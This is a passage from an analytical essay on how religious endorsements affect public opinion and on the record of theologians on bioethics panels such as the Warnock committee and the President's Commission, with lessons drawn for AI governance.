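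The experiment measured what believers said they would do, and people often fail to act on their intentions. In 2006 Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions, and found that a medium-to-large change in intention led to only a small-to-medium change in behaviour. Some of the Christians who became more willing to get vaccinated presumably did not do so.

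Chu and colleagues' result suggests that an AI safety researcher who goes to church might persuade a congregation more easily than one who doesn't, even if they say the same thing. The study did not compare the expert with a pastor, so it does not show whether clergy would do better or worse. Emphasizing a speaker's faith increases trust whether or not the speaker deserves it, so it is as useful to a company that wants to reassure people as it is to someone explaining a real risk. A company could, for example, send its most devout executive to say that its chatbot is safe for children.

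### The climate encyclical and American politics

Pope Francis presented climate change as a moral issue in *Laudato si'*, published in June 2015. The subject was already partisan in the United States, so researchers could see whether Catholics would follow the pope or their party.

Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, ran nationally representative surveys, with extra samples of Catholics, before and after the publication of the pope's encyclical on climate change. Concern did not rise broadly among either Catholics or non-Catholics, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope’s Encyclical Did Not Raise Broad Public Concern Over Climate Change*. Liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more worried about the climate than other liberals, while conservatives who had heard of it were less worried than other conservatives. Conservative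 Catholics, caught between the pope and their political allies, tended to rate him as less credible on the subject.

This is weaker evidence of backlash than it seems, because people were not randomly assigned to hear about the encyclical. People who follow politics closely are more likely to have heard of it, and they are also more likely to hold the usual opinions of their side. Part of the gap that Li and colleagues found would therefore have existed even if Francis had written nothing.

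Asheley Landrum and colleagues studied how the encyclical might influence beliefs about the climate. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope’s Encyclical Boosted His Credibility on Climate Change, Especially Among Liberals* explains that the encyclical made the pope seem more credible on the subject, and that any influence on people's beliefs came through this credibility rather than directly. On this account, listeners first decide whether a speaker is credible, and only then whether to adopt the speaker's view. Liberals could easily find Francis credible because he agreed with them, while a conservative Catholic could keep both his faith and his opinion by deciding that popes know little about the climate.

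Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities reached a more hopeful conclusion after surveying Americans in the spring of 2015 and again that autumn. Concern about global warming had risen between the surveys, especially among Catholics. In the autumn, 17 per cent of Americans and 35 per cent of Catholics said the pope's position had influenced their views. But Francis had toured the United States in late September, just before the second survey, so the results reflect the tour as well as his encyclical. People are also poor judges of what changed their minds. Someone who likes the pope may say that he influenced them when they already agreed with him.

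Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?*, used panel data, which record the same people's answers at different times, so changes between surveys can't come from reaching different people. They distinguished between the pope convincing Catholics that scientists agree about climate change and convincing them that protecting the environment is a moral duty, and found that both played a role. The first is surprising, since a pope has no special authority over scientific facts.

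In a survey experiment with about 1,200 Americans, Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues showed some of them a photograph of Pope Francis before asking about climate change. Those who saw it were more likely to regard climate change as a moral issue, and the effect was larger among Republicans. This does not fit easily with a simple account of partisan backlash. Perhaps a reminder that the pope cares about an issue affects people differently from months of commentary on whose side he has taken.

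These results conflict less than they seem to. About a fifth of American adults are Catholic. Even if the encyclical had raised concern among Catholics by 5 points and had no effect on anyone else, the national average would have risen by about 1 point, which is too little for most polls to detect.

### How a flat average can hide a split

In this made-up example, an endorsement wins over some people and puts others off. Suppose that 30 per cent of a country follows a religious body, and that 60 per cent of both followers and non-followers support a law requiring safety tests for frontier AI models. The body then endorses the law, and support rises by 5 points among followers, to 65 per cent, but falls by 2 points among non-followers, to 58 per cent.

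Overall support is now 0.3 × 65 + 0.7 × 58 = 60.1 per cent, a rise of 0.1 point, which is too small for an ordinary poll to detect. The two groups, which used to agree, now differ by 7 points.

More generally, if a share *s* of people are followers, and the endorsement raises their support by *a* points and lowers everyone else's by *b*, the overall change is *sa* − (1 − *s*)*b*, which is zero when *s* = *b*/(*a* + *b*). With these numbers that is two-sevenths, or about 29 per cent, so a body with a smaller following would reduce support for the law by endorsing it. The table shows the overall change in points when followers' support rises by 5.

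| Followers, as a share of the population | Everyone else falls by 2 | Everyone else does not move | Everyone else rises by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.3 | +0.5 | +2.3 |
| 20% | −0.6 | +1.0 | +2.6 |
| 30% | +0.1 | +1.5 | +2.9 |
| 50% | +1.5 | +2.5 | +3.5 |

For a small religious body, the reaction of outsiders matters more than the loyalty of its own members because there are so many more outsiders. The studies do not establish which column to use. The results for conservatives in the survey by Li and colleagues suggest the first column, while those for non-Catholic households in the Latin American study suggest the last.

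The gap widens in this example because the two groups started level. If the followers had started 7 points behind everyone else, the same movements would have closed the gap. That was roughly the hope for *Laudato si'*, that it would win over conservative Catholics who cared less about the climate than other Americans did. An endorsement is more likely to bring a country together if the leader's followers are currently the doubters.

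### Whom Americans trust on AI

Most polls about who should govern AI cover scientists, companies and governments. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults that the polling firm Bryson Gillette conducted in autumn 2025. Asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with the companies that develop AI in fourth place. They most trusted university researchers for guidance on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents the same survey and uses it to argue for strong independent oversight.

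Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) reports another survey, of 2,036 people, in which 56 per cent trusted independent experts to govern AI, compared with 50 per cent for technology companies and 35 per cent for the federal government. Partisan differences in trust in the government can change quickly. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively.

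No pollster appears to have published a direct comparison of Americans' trust in clergy, scientists, companies and the government on AI. In late 2024, Gallup found that about 30 per cent of Americans rated the honesty and ethics of clergy as high or very high, down from 67 per cent in 1985. But answers to Gallup's broader question may reflect anything from sermons to abuse scandals, and people who rate clergy poorly in general may still trust their own pastor.

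Clergy might have the most influence among people who trust no one else on AI safety. In Bryson Gillette's survey, one respondent in five trusted nobody for guidance on the subject. The figure was 29 per cent among conservatives and among rural Americans, and 31 per cent among Republican women. These groups are more religious than the country as a whole, so a pastor might reach some people whom a university researcher can't, though nobody seems to have tested this.

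Many Americans may also not see AI as a question on which they need moral guidance. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. Only 24 per cent agreed that creating AI is a matter of right and wrong, while 39 per cent disagreed. On average, respondents still wanted 42 per cent of future public debate about AI policy devoted to the public's values, and 57 per cent to science. And 59 per cent agreed that using AI in science and technology will cross boundaries that should never be crossed, so people may have moral worries about a technology without calling them moral.

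### Opinion before and after *Magnifica humanitas*

A few days after Pope Leo XIV presented his encyclical in May, a poll for The Economist asked Americans whether they agreed with two of its ideas, which were lightly edited and presented without his name. YouGov (2026) reports that 83 per cent agreed that AI does not know from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean, and 61 per cent agreed that people can embrace AI to relieve suffering if they do not abandon the human capacity for relationship and love. People who disliked the pope agreed about as often as those who liked him.

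Respondents did not know that they were agreeing with the pope, so the poll shows that his ideas are popular, not that his endorsement makes them more so. Some coverage nevertheless described these answers as support for him. *Poll finds pope has high favorability rating after AI encyclical* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that Americans said they agreed with Leo. Agreement was also easy to get, as 65 per cent of respondents agreed with the chief executive of Google that AI will open up new ways of doing things that nobody can yet imagine.

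An earlier poll about the war in Iran suggests that naming the pope can change the result a good deal. In April, more Republicans agreed than disagreed with each of Leo's statements in the poll. But when they had to choose between Leo and the pair of President Trump and Vice President Vance, 10 per cent of Republicans agreed more with the pope and 66 per cent with the politicians, according to YouGov (2026). Among Democrats, 85 per cent sided with Leo. Catholics preferred him by a fairly narrow margin, 42 per cent to 31.

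The dispute has lowered Leo's standing among the Catholics whom a message about AI regulation might most need to persuade. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026) reports that the share of Catholic Republicans with a favourable view of him fell from 84 per cent in August 2025 to 72 per cent in June 2026, while the unfavourable share rose from 6 to 22 per cent. Leo's public argument with Trump about Iran, which had been going on since April, is a much more obvious cause than the encyclical, although Pew began interviewing the day after the encyclical was presented.

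Several pollsters asked about AI shortly before the encyclical. None of their surveys can measure its effect without a matching one afterwards.

- In March, ACS Technologies, which sells church management software, surveyed 1,500 Americans, about a fifth of them Catholic. ACS Technologies' *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views* (2026) says that many Catholics already shared the pope's conviction that AI should serve people and not replace them.
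- In April, the Elon University Poll in North Carolina found far more opposition than support for data centres, and strong support for limiting AI in schools. Its director, Jason Husser, told the Herald-Star (2026) that parts of the encyclical resonate with many Americans, though far from all.
- In early May, YouGov found that 71 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast. Just after the encyclical it was 65 per cent.

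YouGov's two figures are the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement, and they moved the opposite way from what a critic of the AI race would want. But the two questions were only similar, and the polls had no comparison group of people who could not have heard of the encyclical, so they do not show that the pope made Americans more relaxed about AI.

Later polls are even less useful, because nobody could separate the effect of a papal letter from the effect of other news. Scanlon (2026), in *Washington Letter*, describes a September survey for CNN in which 71 per cent of Americans said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. By then, new warnings from technology executives had changed the news so fast that a New York Times poll was partly out of date when the newspaper published it.

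A survey experiment could still test whether the pope's name increases agreement with a statement from the encyclical. Researchers would show the statement to half of a sample with his name and to the other half without it. Recruiting enough Catholics would be difficult. If about half of them agreed with the statement without his name, researchers would need nearly 1,600 in each group, or more than 3,100 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point effect. Pew's survey of 9,750 adults included 1,848 Catholics. A national poll of the usual size includes perhaps 300, so it would usually miss an effect that small.

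### Personal acts and public policy

Religious endorsements have had their clearest effects on things people can do on their own, such as wearing a mask on an imam's advice, stopping contraception, or, for Christians, getting vaccinated. They have changed opinions about climate much less. Party loyalty alone does not explain the difference, because vaccination was already a partisan subject in the United States when Chu and colleagues ran their experiment. Perhaps people find it easier to change a plan than an opinion their friends share.

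This pattern appears across a handful of studies from different countries and decades, and it has exceptions. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy found that Catholics' views on climate change shifted, and the effect in Brazil faded. A proper test would have the same leader make both kinds of request to the same audience, such as asking them to keep companion chatbots away from young children and to support a licence requirement for frontier models.

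The studies agree less about how followers and outsiders respond. The most religious Christians responded most to a doctor who shared their faith, but the least Catholic households responded most to papal visits in Latin America. The response seems to depend on whether listeners trust the speaker on that subject and still have room to change. Church membership is only a rough guide to either. For example, Pope Leo may find it harder to persuade a Catholic Republican who has come to dislike him over Iran than a Lutheran who has no opinion of him.

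AI divides the parties less than climate change does, which could help religious leaders. Eom and colleagues found that 84 per cent of Republicans, 85 per cent of Democrats and 87 per cent of independents saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society. Conservatives therefore have no established party position on AI to defend against a bishop who asks for regulation, whereas they had one on climate change in 2015. That could change if one party adopts the bishop's request and the other feels obliged to oppose it.

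## What religious members did on bioethics committees

For about fifty years, governments have put theologians and scientists on the same official panels to advise on medical experiments, genetic engineering, embryo research and cloning. They hoped, among other things, that people would accept losing more easily if they had been heard. Researchers can test that hope using the panels' reports, their members' votes and what later happened to their rules, but not using surveys about endorsements.

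Religious opponents rarely dropped an objection because a theologian had sat on the committee, and much of the committees' advice never became law. But Britain's limit on embryo research has lasted 36 years.

### The 1980 letter and *Splicing Life*

In June 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that a scientist could patent a living bacterium he had engineered to break down oil. Four days later the heads of three national bodies, the United States Catholic Conference, the Synagogue Council of America and the mainly Protestant National Council of Churches, wrote to President Carter. They asked who would control the new life forms, who would benefit and who would bear the harm. They thought it "naive and unfair" to expect private corporations to give up the profit motive, and they could find no government agency providing adequate oversight. A church could raise many of the same concerns about AI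 models today.

The letter put genetic engineering on the government's agenda. The President's Commission, an official panel of eleven doctors, scholars and lay people, already advised the president on medical ethics. Its mandate did not cover genetic engineering, but it took up the subject that September at the request of Carter's science adviser. In its report *Splicing Life* (1982), the commission agreed with the letter's main complaint, that no single agency was in charge of the field.

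The Commission then asked the three organisations to explain anything distinctively theological in their concern. The organisations sent a Jesuit, a Protestant theologian and Rabbi Seymour Siegel, who was himself a member of the Commission. Twelve other religious scholars commented. None of the three representatives thought gene splicing wrong in itself. They described human beings as co-creators with God, and said that people may use their powers to cure disease and must answer for the results. A month before the report came out, Pope John Paul II had similarly praised gene splicing that aimed to help people with chromosomal diseases, though he condemned experiments on embryos.

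That left the phrase "playing God", which the religious leaders had used in their letter. The Commission went through what it could mean.

1. It might express awe that people are beginning to understand how life works. But awe is not an objection.
2. It might mean that scientists are interfering with nature. But so does an optician who prescribes glasses.
3. It might mean that scientists are creating new forms of life by crossing species. But so does a farmer who breeds a mule.
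4. It might mean that people know too little to foresee what their creations will do.

Only the last reading held up as a general objection, and on that reading gene splicing is risky rather than wrong. A regulator with no religious beliefs could deal with that risk. The Commission left open whether mixing human and animal genes is wrong in itself, a question it thought deserved serious study.

It also designed an oversight body of eleven to fifteen members from outside government, most of whom could be non-scientists. Federal agencies would have had to publish its recommendations and give reasons for adopting or rejecting them. Congress never created the body, but the National Institutes of Health broadened an existing committee's work to cover gene therapy in patients. That committee reviewed the first approved trial, in 1990, and refused to consider treatments that would alter the genes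 patients pass on to their children.

The Commission responded much less fully to the complaint about profit. The three leaders had asked Congress to revise patent law, but the Commission felt it had no basis for judging patents, and in 1988 the US Patent Office granted a patent on a mouse.

The report did not satisfy many church leaders. In June 1983 about 60 of them signed a resolution asking Congress to prohibit genetic engineering of human germline cells, which carry genes to the next generation, according to Christianity Today's *Diverse Christian Leaders Unite against Genetic Engineering* (1983). Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against biotechnology, had organised it. The signers included the presiding bishop of the Episcopal Church, the television preacher Jerry Falwell and 22 Catholic bishops, and they argued that once people begin there is "really no logical place to stop" (Hilts, *Clergymen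 Ask Ban on Efforts To Alter Genes*, 1983). Jewish leaders also signed, as did the liberal Methodist bishop who headed the National Council of Churches, one of the organisations behind the 1980 letter, according to Time's *Clergymen warn about the implications of genetic engineering*.

The Commission and the church leaders partly agreed, since the Commission had also asked for especially close scrutiny of inheritable changes. But it wanted to consider individual cases, and the leaders wanted a prohibition. Scholars a church sends to a government panel may be more interested in distinctions than its bishops. The 1980 letter did not represent evangelicals like Falwell either. Christianity Today complained, in an editorial that mentions the three organisations' appeal, that evangelicals had too often given up leadership on such questions and merely reacted.

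American law has since moved closer to the resolution than to the report. Since 2015 Congress has used its spending bills to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with a genetically altered embryo.

### The Warnock committee and the fourteen days

In July 1982, four years after the first birth from in vitro fertilisation, the British government appointed sixteen people to advise on the new techniques, with the philosopher Mary Warnock as chair. They included doctors, lawyers, social workers and Anthony Dyson, an Anglican theologian at Manchester. Another member, the Catholic neurologist John Marshall, had served on the papal commission on birth control in the 1960s. Warnock herself was a practising Anglican who sat on the Archbishop of Canterbury's medical ethics group, as the theologian Robin Gill wrote in the *Church Times* after her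 death.

The committee also took evidence from the Chief Rabbi, the Catholic bishops, the Church of England, two Islamic missions and many others, and received 695 letters and submissions from the public. The Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), usually called the Warnock Report, records that the members regretted not having heard from more minority groups.

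Warnock's committee declined to say when human life begins because it thought the question mixes facts with moral judgments. It asked instead how people ought to treat a human embryo, and concluded that the embryo should have a special status, with some legal protection but less than a child has. A majority concluded that scientists could do research on embryos under licence for a limited time.

The members admitted that development is continuous and that no one stage matters more than another, but they thought that public anxiety called for a precise limit on embryo research. Some utilitarians proposed stopping a few days before the neural tube begins to close at 22 or 23 days, so that the embryo could not possibly feel pain. The obstetricians' professional body suggested 17 days and the British Medical Association 14. The committee chose 14 days, just before a line of cells called the primitive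 streak appears on about the fifteenth day. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so the streak appears roughly when it becomes one individual.

Marshall and two social workers opposed all experiments on embryos. Dyson, the theologian, joined a barrister, a general practitioner and the head of a Welsh health authority in accepting research on embryos left over from fertility treatment but opposing making embryos for research. The committee therefore approved research in principle by thirteen to three, but approved making embryos for it by only nine to seven.

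Neither group of dissenters relied on religious doctrine. Marshall and his allies argued that an embryo, unlike a sperm or an egg, will develop into a person in the right surroundings. They also predicted that doctors would start collecting more embryos than their patients needed, and that scientists would soon want a limit longer than fourteen days.

Disagreement continued after the report. In October 1984 the government told the House of Lords that it expected no consensus on all the recommendations, according to Hansard (1984), the record of parliamentary debates. The next month petitioners to the House of Commons welcomed the committee's statement that the embryo's status is "a matter of fundamental principle" (Hansard). Opponents of research could agree with the principle and then ask why scientists should be allowed to destroy something with a special status. In February 1985 MPs voted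 by 238 to 66 for a bill to ban embryo research. The bill failed only because its opponents used up the available time.

Five years later MPs voted by 364 to 193 to allow the research. They had the same report, but other things had changed. Scientists and patients had formed a campaign called Progress in 1985 to explain what the research was for. Days before the vote, doctors in London announced pregnancies from embryos they had tested for inherited disease. Supporters had also begun to call an embryo of less than fourteen days a "pre-embryo", which made it sound less like a person. In the House of Lords the Archbishop of York, John Habgood, who had trained as a physiologist, spoke in favour. He may have done more for the rule in Parliament than Dyson did on the committee.

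The resulting law, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, made it a crime to keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than fourteen days (*Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?*). It also created an authority to license and inspect clinics and laboratories. *Ethics, Embryos and Evidence* (Hammond Browning, 2015) treats the Warnock Report as the basis of the Act.

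The United States government's Ethics Advisory Board, whose members included the Jesuit theologian Richard McCormick, recommended the same fourteen-day limit in May 1979, five years before Warnock. By late 1982, as the President's Commission noted, the government had still not acted on the report. Another American panel supported the limit in 1994, and Congress responded within two years by cutting off federal money for research that destroys embryos. American scientists observed the limit as a professional norm, without a law. Mixed panels that included a theologian recommended the same limit in both countries, but Britain's has legal force because Parliament enacted it.

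The fourteen-day rule also restricted scientists very little at first. In 1979 they struggled to keep embryos alive in a dish at all, and fourteen days seemed like more than enough, according to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*. The limit first restricted their work in 2016, when two teams, one American and one British, grew embryos for nearly two weeks and stopped because of the rule (*Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*).

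Calls to move the 14-day limit, such as *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, appeared within two years, and in 2021 the main international society for stem cell research removed growing embryos past 14 days from its list of forbidden experiments. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent British body, found a strong case for extending the limit to at most 30 days under strict conditions. It had worked with a publicly funded programme on a UK-wide public dialogue, described in Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025), which gave ordinary people a role that the Warnock committee had given mainly to organisations and letter-writers.

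The anti-abortion group Right to Life UK called the plan "extreme and inhumane" and told the government to reject it, according to LifeNews' *UK Scientists Want to Kill Unborn Babies With Beating Hearts* (2026). Critics of the present law also still appeal to Warnock's wording. *A briefing on the HFEA consultation*, for example, stresses that respect for the embryo's special status is still the stated basis of British legislation. Marshall's group was right that scientists would ask for more time, but the limit has not changed in the 36 years since the Act.

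### Two American commissions on cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. President Clinton gave his National Bioethics Advisory Commission 90 days to report on cloning people. In March it heard Catholic, Protestant, Jewish and Muslim thinkers, who disagreed. Gilbert Meilaender, a Lutheran theologian, argued that a child parents beget is their equal, while a child they make to a design is closer to a product. Moshe Tendler, an Orthodox rabbi, could imagine approving cloning for an infertile man who was the last survivor of a family murdered in the Holocaust.

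The commission gave these views a chapter in its report that June, but it based its main recommendation on safety, since almost all the attempts before Dolly had failed and a botched human clone would be a damaged child. It proposed a ban that would lapse after three to five years unless renewed, but Congress did not pass it. Almost everyone who testified could accept the safety argument, but, like the argument from civilian casualties against autonomous weapons, it would no longer apply once the technology improved. Meilaender's objection would still apply.

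In 2001, after restricting federal money for research on embryonic stem cells, President George W. Bush created the President's Council on Bioethics and put Leon Kass in charge. Kass, a physician and humanities professor, had advised on *Splicing Life* and had since become well known for arguing that disgust at cloning can contain wisdom people cannot fully put into words. Bush's order allowed the Council to set out competing views instead of seeking agreement. At its first meeting, the members discussed a Nathaniel Hawthorne story about a scientist who kills his wife while trying to remove her birthmark. Meilaender was now a member, along with the Catholic legal philosopher Robert George and the Protestant ethicist William May.

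The Council's 2002 report on cloning gave far more space to what children are and what people owe them. All the members who voted opposed cloning to produce babies. Ten favoured a four-year moratorium on cloning embryos for research, and seven, including May, favoured allowing it under regulation. In 2003 the House of Representatives passed a ban on both kinds of cloning by 241 to 155, but the Senate never did, and the United States still has no federal law against cloning a person.

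In February 2004 the White House told Elizabeth Blackburn, a cell biologist who had voted with the seven, that it would not keep her on. She had complained that the Council's reports presented the science of stem cells unfairly. May left at the same time. The three replacements seemed more sympathetic to Bush's policy, and more than 170 scientists and ethicists signed a letter of protest. Kass denied that politics played any part. Blackburn shared a Nobel Prize in 2009, the year President Obama loosened the stem cell restrictions and dissolved the Council.

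One of the two departing members taught Christian ethics, although people often remember the episode as a clash between religion and science. The two had voted the same way. The White House could change the balance of the panel whenever terms expired, and after 2004 many scientists stopped regarding the Council's conclusions as the result of an open argument. A panel's religious balance does not reassure people if the person who appoints its members can change it after seeing how they vote.

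### Reserved places in France, customary ones in Germany

When the French government created its national ethics committee in 1983, it reserved five seats for members the president would appoint from the country's "main philosophical and spiritual families". The phrase names no religion, and secular thought counts as a family. The Marxist philosopher Lucien Sève, for example, was a member for the committee's first seventeen years. Researchers and people chosen for their competence or interest in ethics hold most of the other seats.

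The committee tries to agree on a common text and lets members who cannot accept it publish their reasons. In September 2022 it concluded that France could permit some assistance in dying under strict conditions, and eight members signed a reservation. Only five members hold spiritual or philosophical seats, so at least three of the eight came from the rest of the committee, and the dispute evidently did not simply divide religious members from the others.

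The reserved places did not commit the religions to the committee's conclusions either. In May 2025 leaders of the main faiths in France jointly condemned a bill on assisted dying, and the National Assembly passed it later that month by 305 votes to 199. A Catholic member sits as an individual, and the bishops are free to disagree with the committee. This protects the member's independence, but it also means the government cannot treat the member's agreement as the Church's.

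France's rules on these subjects are meant to be revised. Parliament passed bioethics laws in 1994, 2004, 2011 and 2021, each with a date for the next review. In 1986 the committee suggested a seven-day limit for embryo research. Parliament banned the research outright in 1994, allowed exceptions in 2004 and adopted a fourteen-day limit in 2021. *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) discusses what the next revision might change. Losing is easier to accept when the question will be reopened in about seven years, and this may do as much as the five seats to make the rules acceptable.

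The German Ethics Council has 26 members, half proposed by parliament and half by the government. The law reserves no seats for churches, but bishops and theologians have regularly sat on it, and the Protestant theologian Peter Dabrock chaired it from 2016 to 2020. In 2011 the Council considered whether doctors may test embryos for genetic disease before implanting them. Thirteen members favoured allowing the tests within limits and eleven wanted a ban. The Catholic bishop Anton Losinger and the Catholic priest and theologian Eberhard Schockenhoff were among the eleven. Four months later parliament allowed the tests in limited cases by 326 votes to 260.

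These panels mostly reproduced the disagreement outside them, as representative panels should, and they gave legislators well-argued versions of both positions. But a bishop has little reason to consider a matter settled by a vote of thirteen to eleven.

### Whether the panels pushed theology out

The sociologist John Evans thinks that official panels changed what people could argue about. In *Playing God?* (2002) he studied the debate over human genetic engineering from 1959 to 1995, partly by tracing which authors cited one another. He distinguishes "thick" debates, in which people argue about which aims to pursue, from "thin" ones, in which they take a few aims for granted and argue about how best to achieve them.

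Suppose parents could choose their child's height. In a thick debate, someone might ask whether parents should design their children at all, and how that would affect the love between parent and child. In a thin debate, people would ask whether the procedure is safe, whether the parents consented and whether poor families could afford it.

Theologians helped lead the thick debate of the 1960s. Evans argues that they lost influence when the discussion moved to government commissions, which answer to officials rather than to the public. Officials have to defend their decisions to people of every belief, so they favour a short list of widely shared principles. In bioethics, the standard list is justice, respect for people's choices, doing good and avoiding harm. Arguments that did not fit the list came to look private or confused.

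*Splicing Life* supports him quite well. The Commission asked what was uniquely theological in the churches' concerns, found that thoughtful secular observers shared most of them, and concluded that it need not examine them in religious terms. A religious worry thus had no separate weight if others shared it, and the Commission would have struggled to base public policy on one that nobody else shared. By 1989 some religious groups were using the same secular vocabulary. In *Universal Principles of Biomedical Ethics and Their Application to Gene-Splicing*, Bird (1989), writing as a regional director of the Christian Medical & Dental Society, applied general bioethical principles to gene splicing.

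But the panels did not force this language on unwilling theologians. James Childress, a scholar of religious ethics, helped write the textbook that made the four principles famous. He was one of the religious commentators on *Splicing Life* and later a member of Clinton's commission. Evans could reply that he is explaining which arguments succeeded in that setting, whoever made them. Still, the theologians in 1982 may have found no absolute objection to gene splicing because their traditions did not contain one.

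Britain fits his account less well. Warnock's committee said in its foreword that weighing benefits against harms could not settle these questions, and that people want "some barriers that are not to be crossed". The embryo's special status is a claim about what human life deserves, and it is not one of the four principles. The committee put this thick idea into a report that became law, perhaps because it kept the idea vague enough for Dyson and the scientists to share.

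Kass's Council came closer to the kind of debate Evans found missing, and its reports are probably the most interesting of these documents, but it did not bring agreement any nearer. Neither the Council nor Clinton's commission, which kept to the thin argument about safety, got a law passed, so the style of argument explains less about what happens in Congress than one might think. A defender of public reason would add that a state should prefer widely shared principles when it uses force. Evans's point still holds in a narrower form, because an advisory panel does not coerce anyone and can discuss more than a legislature can act on.

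### Whether ethics bodies manufacture their own authority

In *Designs on Nature* (2005), Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and politics at Harvard, compares the politics of biotechnology in the United States, Britain and Germany. In her account, ethics bodies advise governments and also help make their decisions legitimate. They settle which questions count as ethical, who is competent to discuss them, and where to draw the line between permitted and forbidden, which can seem like a fact of nature once it has worked for some years.

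The Warnock committee tied its 14-day limit on embryo research to the appearance of the primitive streak, but it said openly that no stage of development mattered more than another and that it needed a date to reassure the public. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* similarly describes the inquiry as a way to make scientists' work more "socially palatable" and to produce workable rules rather than perfect philosophy. Yet people now often explain the limit as if embryology had required it.

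Jasanoff also thinks that countries differ in whom they trust. The British trust experienced people with a record of public service, such as Warnock, an Oxford philosopher and former headmistress. Germans trust bodies that represent every important group. Americans expect experts to argue in public, and they distrust anyone who claims to be impartial. A bishop would therefore add more authority to a committee in Germany than to one in the United States, and copying another country's committee may not reproduce its effects.

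Jasanoff's theory is hard to test, because a panel's success can be attributed to legitimacy it produced and its failure to a poor fit with the national culture. Seven months after the Warnock Report, MPs voted more than three to one for a ban on research, which suggests that the report did not produce legitimacy by itself. They accepted its rule after patients had begun to benefit, which looks more like output legitimacy than the effect of a well-chosen committee. The report probably still mattered in 1990, because it gave MPs who were by then inclined to allow research a limit that scientists had not devised for that vote.

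Jasanoff's account also covers only sociological legitimacy, meaning whether people accept a rule, and a government could win acceptance for a bad rule as well as a good one. A theologian who joins such a panel lends it some credibility whether or not the other members listen to what the theologian says.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Some of these bodies have already examined AI. In March 2023 the German Ethics Council, whose members included theologians, published a long opinion on AI in medicine, schools, public communication and government offices. It argued that AI should widen people's possibilities and not reduce them, but AI companies did not have to respond.

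The Warnock committee advised British ministers, who could put its recommendations before Parliament, and Parliament could make violations punishable by prison. Scientists worked with embryos in a limited number of licensed clinics and laboratories, where an inspector could check an embryo's age from the date on its dish. Most of the panels that AI companies have assembled advise the company, which can take the advice, ignore it or stop asking. A mixed panel on AI would resemble Warnock's only if a legislature had asked for its advice and had a regulator ready to enforce the resulting rules.

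A similar limit for AI would also need something to count, and the nearest equivalent to the fourteen days is probably the amount of computing used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which brings extra duties but no ban. Like fourteen days, the figure is somewhat arbitrary and fairly easy to check. But the stage an embryo reaches by day fourteen has not changed since 1984, while developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing, so a fixed computing threshold would mean less every year.

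Warnock also had more time. No embryo came close to the limit until thirty-two years after her report, so Parliament could safely take six years to pass the law. Frontier companies release new models every few months. Embryos in British labs also stay in Britain, while a model licensed in one country can have users everywhere.

AI should be easier for a mixed panel than embryo research in one respect, because few religious bodies think that training a language model is wrong in itself. People who believe that an embryo has a right to life think the experiment itself is wrong, so no licence condition could have satisfied Marshall. Religious bodies' objections to AI are mostly to particular uses, to the replacement of workers and to how few people are in charge, and on all of these a panel could find terms that both sides would prefer to no agreement. Autonomous weapons are the clearest exception,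 because many believers think using them is wrong in itself.

The oversight body that the President's Commission outlined in 1982 may be the most useful idea for AI governance in these reports. The Commission left open whether the body should have regulatory powers, but agencies would at least have had to respond publicly to its recommendations and give reasons. A body with only that power would avoid the objection that unelected people, including clergy, should not write law. A legislature could require an AI regulator, or a company applying for a licence, to respond in the same way.

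## Who gets the seats, and whom that strengthens

When a government or company chooses a religious body to consult, it strengthens that body against those it did not choose, including dissenters within the same faith. The bioethics panels carried less of this risk because most disbanded after reporting or replaced their members every few years. Some religious bodies, however, have kept an official place for decades.

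A body can turn a seat into lasting power in four ways, and they tend to reinforce one another.

- Official recognition: officials treat one body as the voice of a faith, and newspapers and companies start to do the same.
- Control of access: the body helps to decide who else gets a hearing, or which subjects come up.
- Income: the place brings in fees, grants or salaries, which pay for staff that rivals cannot afford.
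- Use against rivals: the body persuades officials to restrict its opponents or dissenters.

### The Ulama Council and the halal label

Indonesia's Ulama Council, which ruled on the measles vaccine in 2018, has used all four. President Soeharto founded it in 1975 to bring leading Muslims under his influence and give his policies religious approval, according to *Indonesia* (2008), a briefing by Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation. The first members were 26 scholars (one from each province), ten representatives of national Islamic organisations, four chaplains from the armed forces and police, and thirteen men who served in a private capacity. Several of the ten organisations were little more than fronts for the ruling party, so the membership was less broad than it looked.

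In 1989 the council set up an institute to test food, medicines and cosmetics, and for about thirty years no one else in Indonesia could certify a product as halal. A two-year certificate reportedly cost a small or medium-sized business about three million rupiah, then roughly 300 Australian dollars (Indonesia at Melbourne's *Fair trade and fatwas*). Businesses complained to the competition regulator. An official at the institute replied that there was no monopoly, because companies applied voluntarily (Tempo's *MUI Suspected of Monopolizing Halal Certification Business*).

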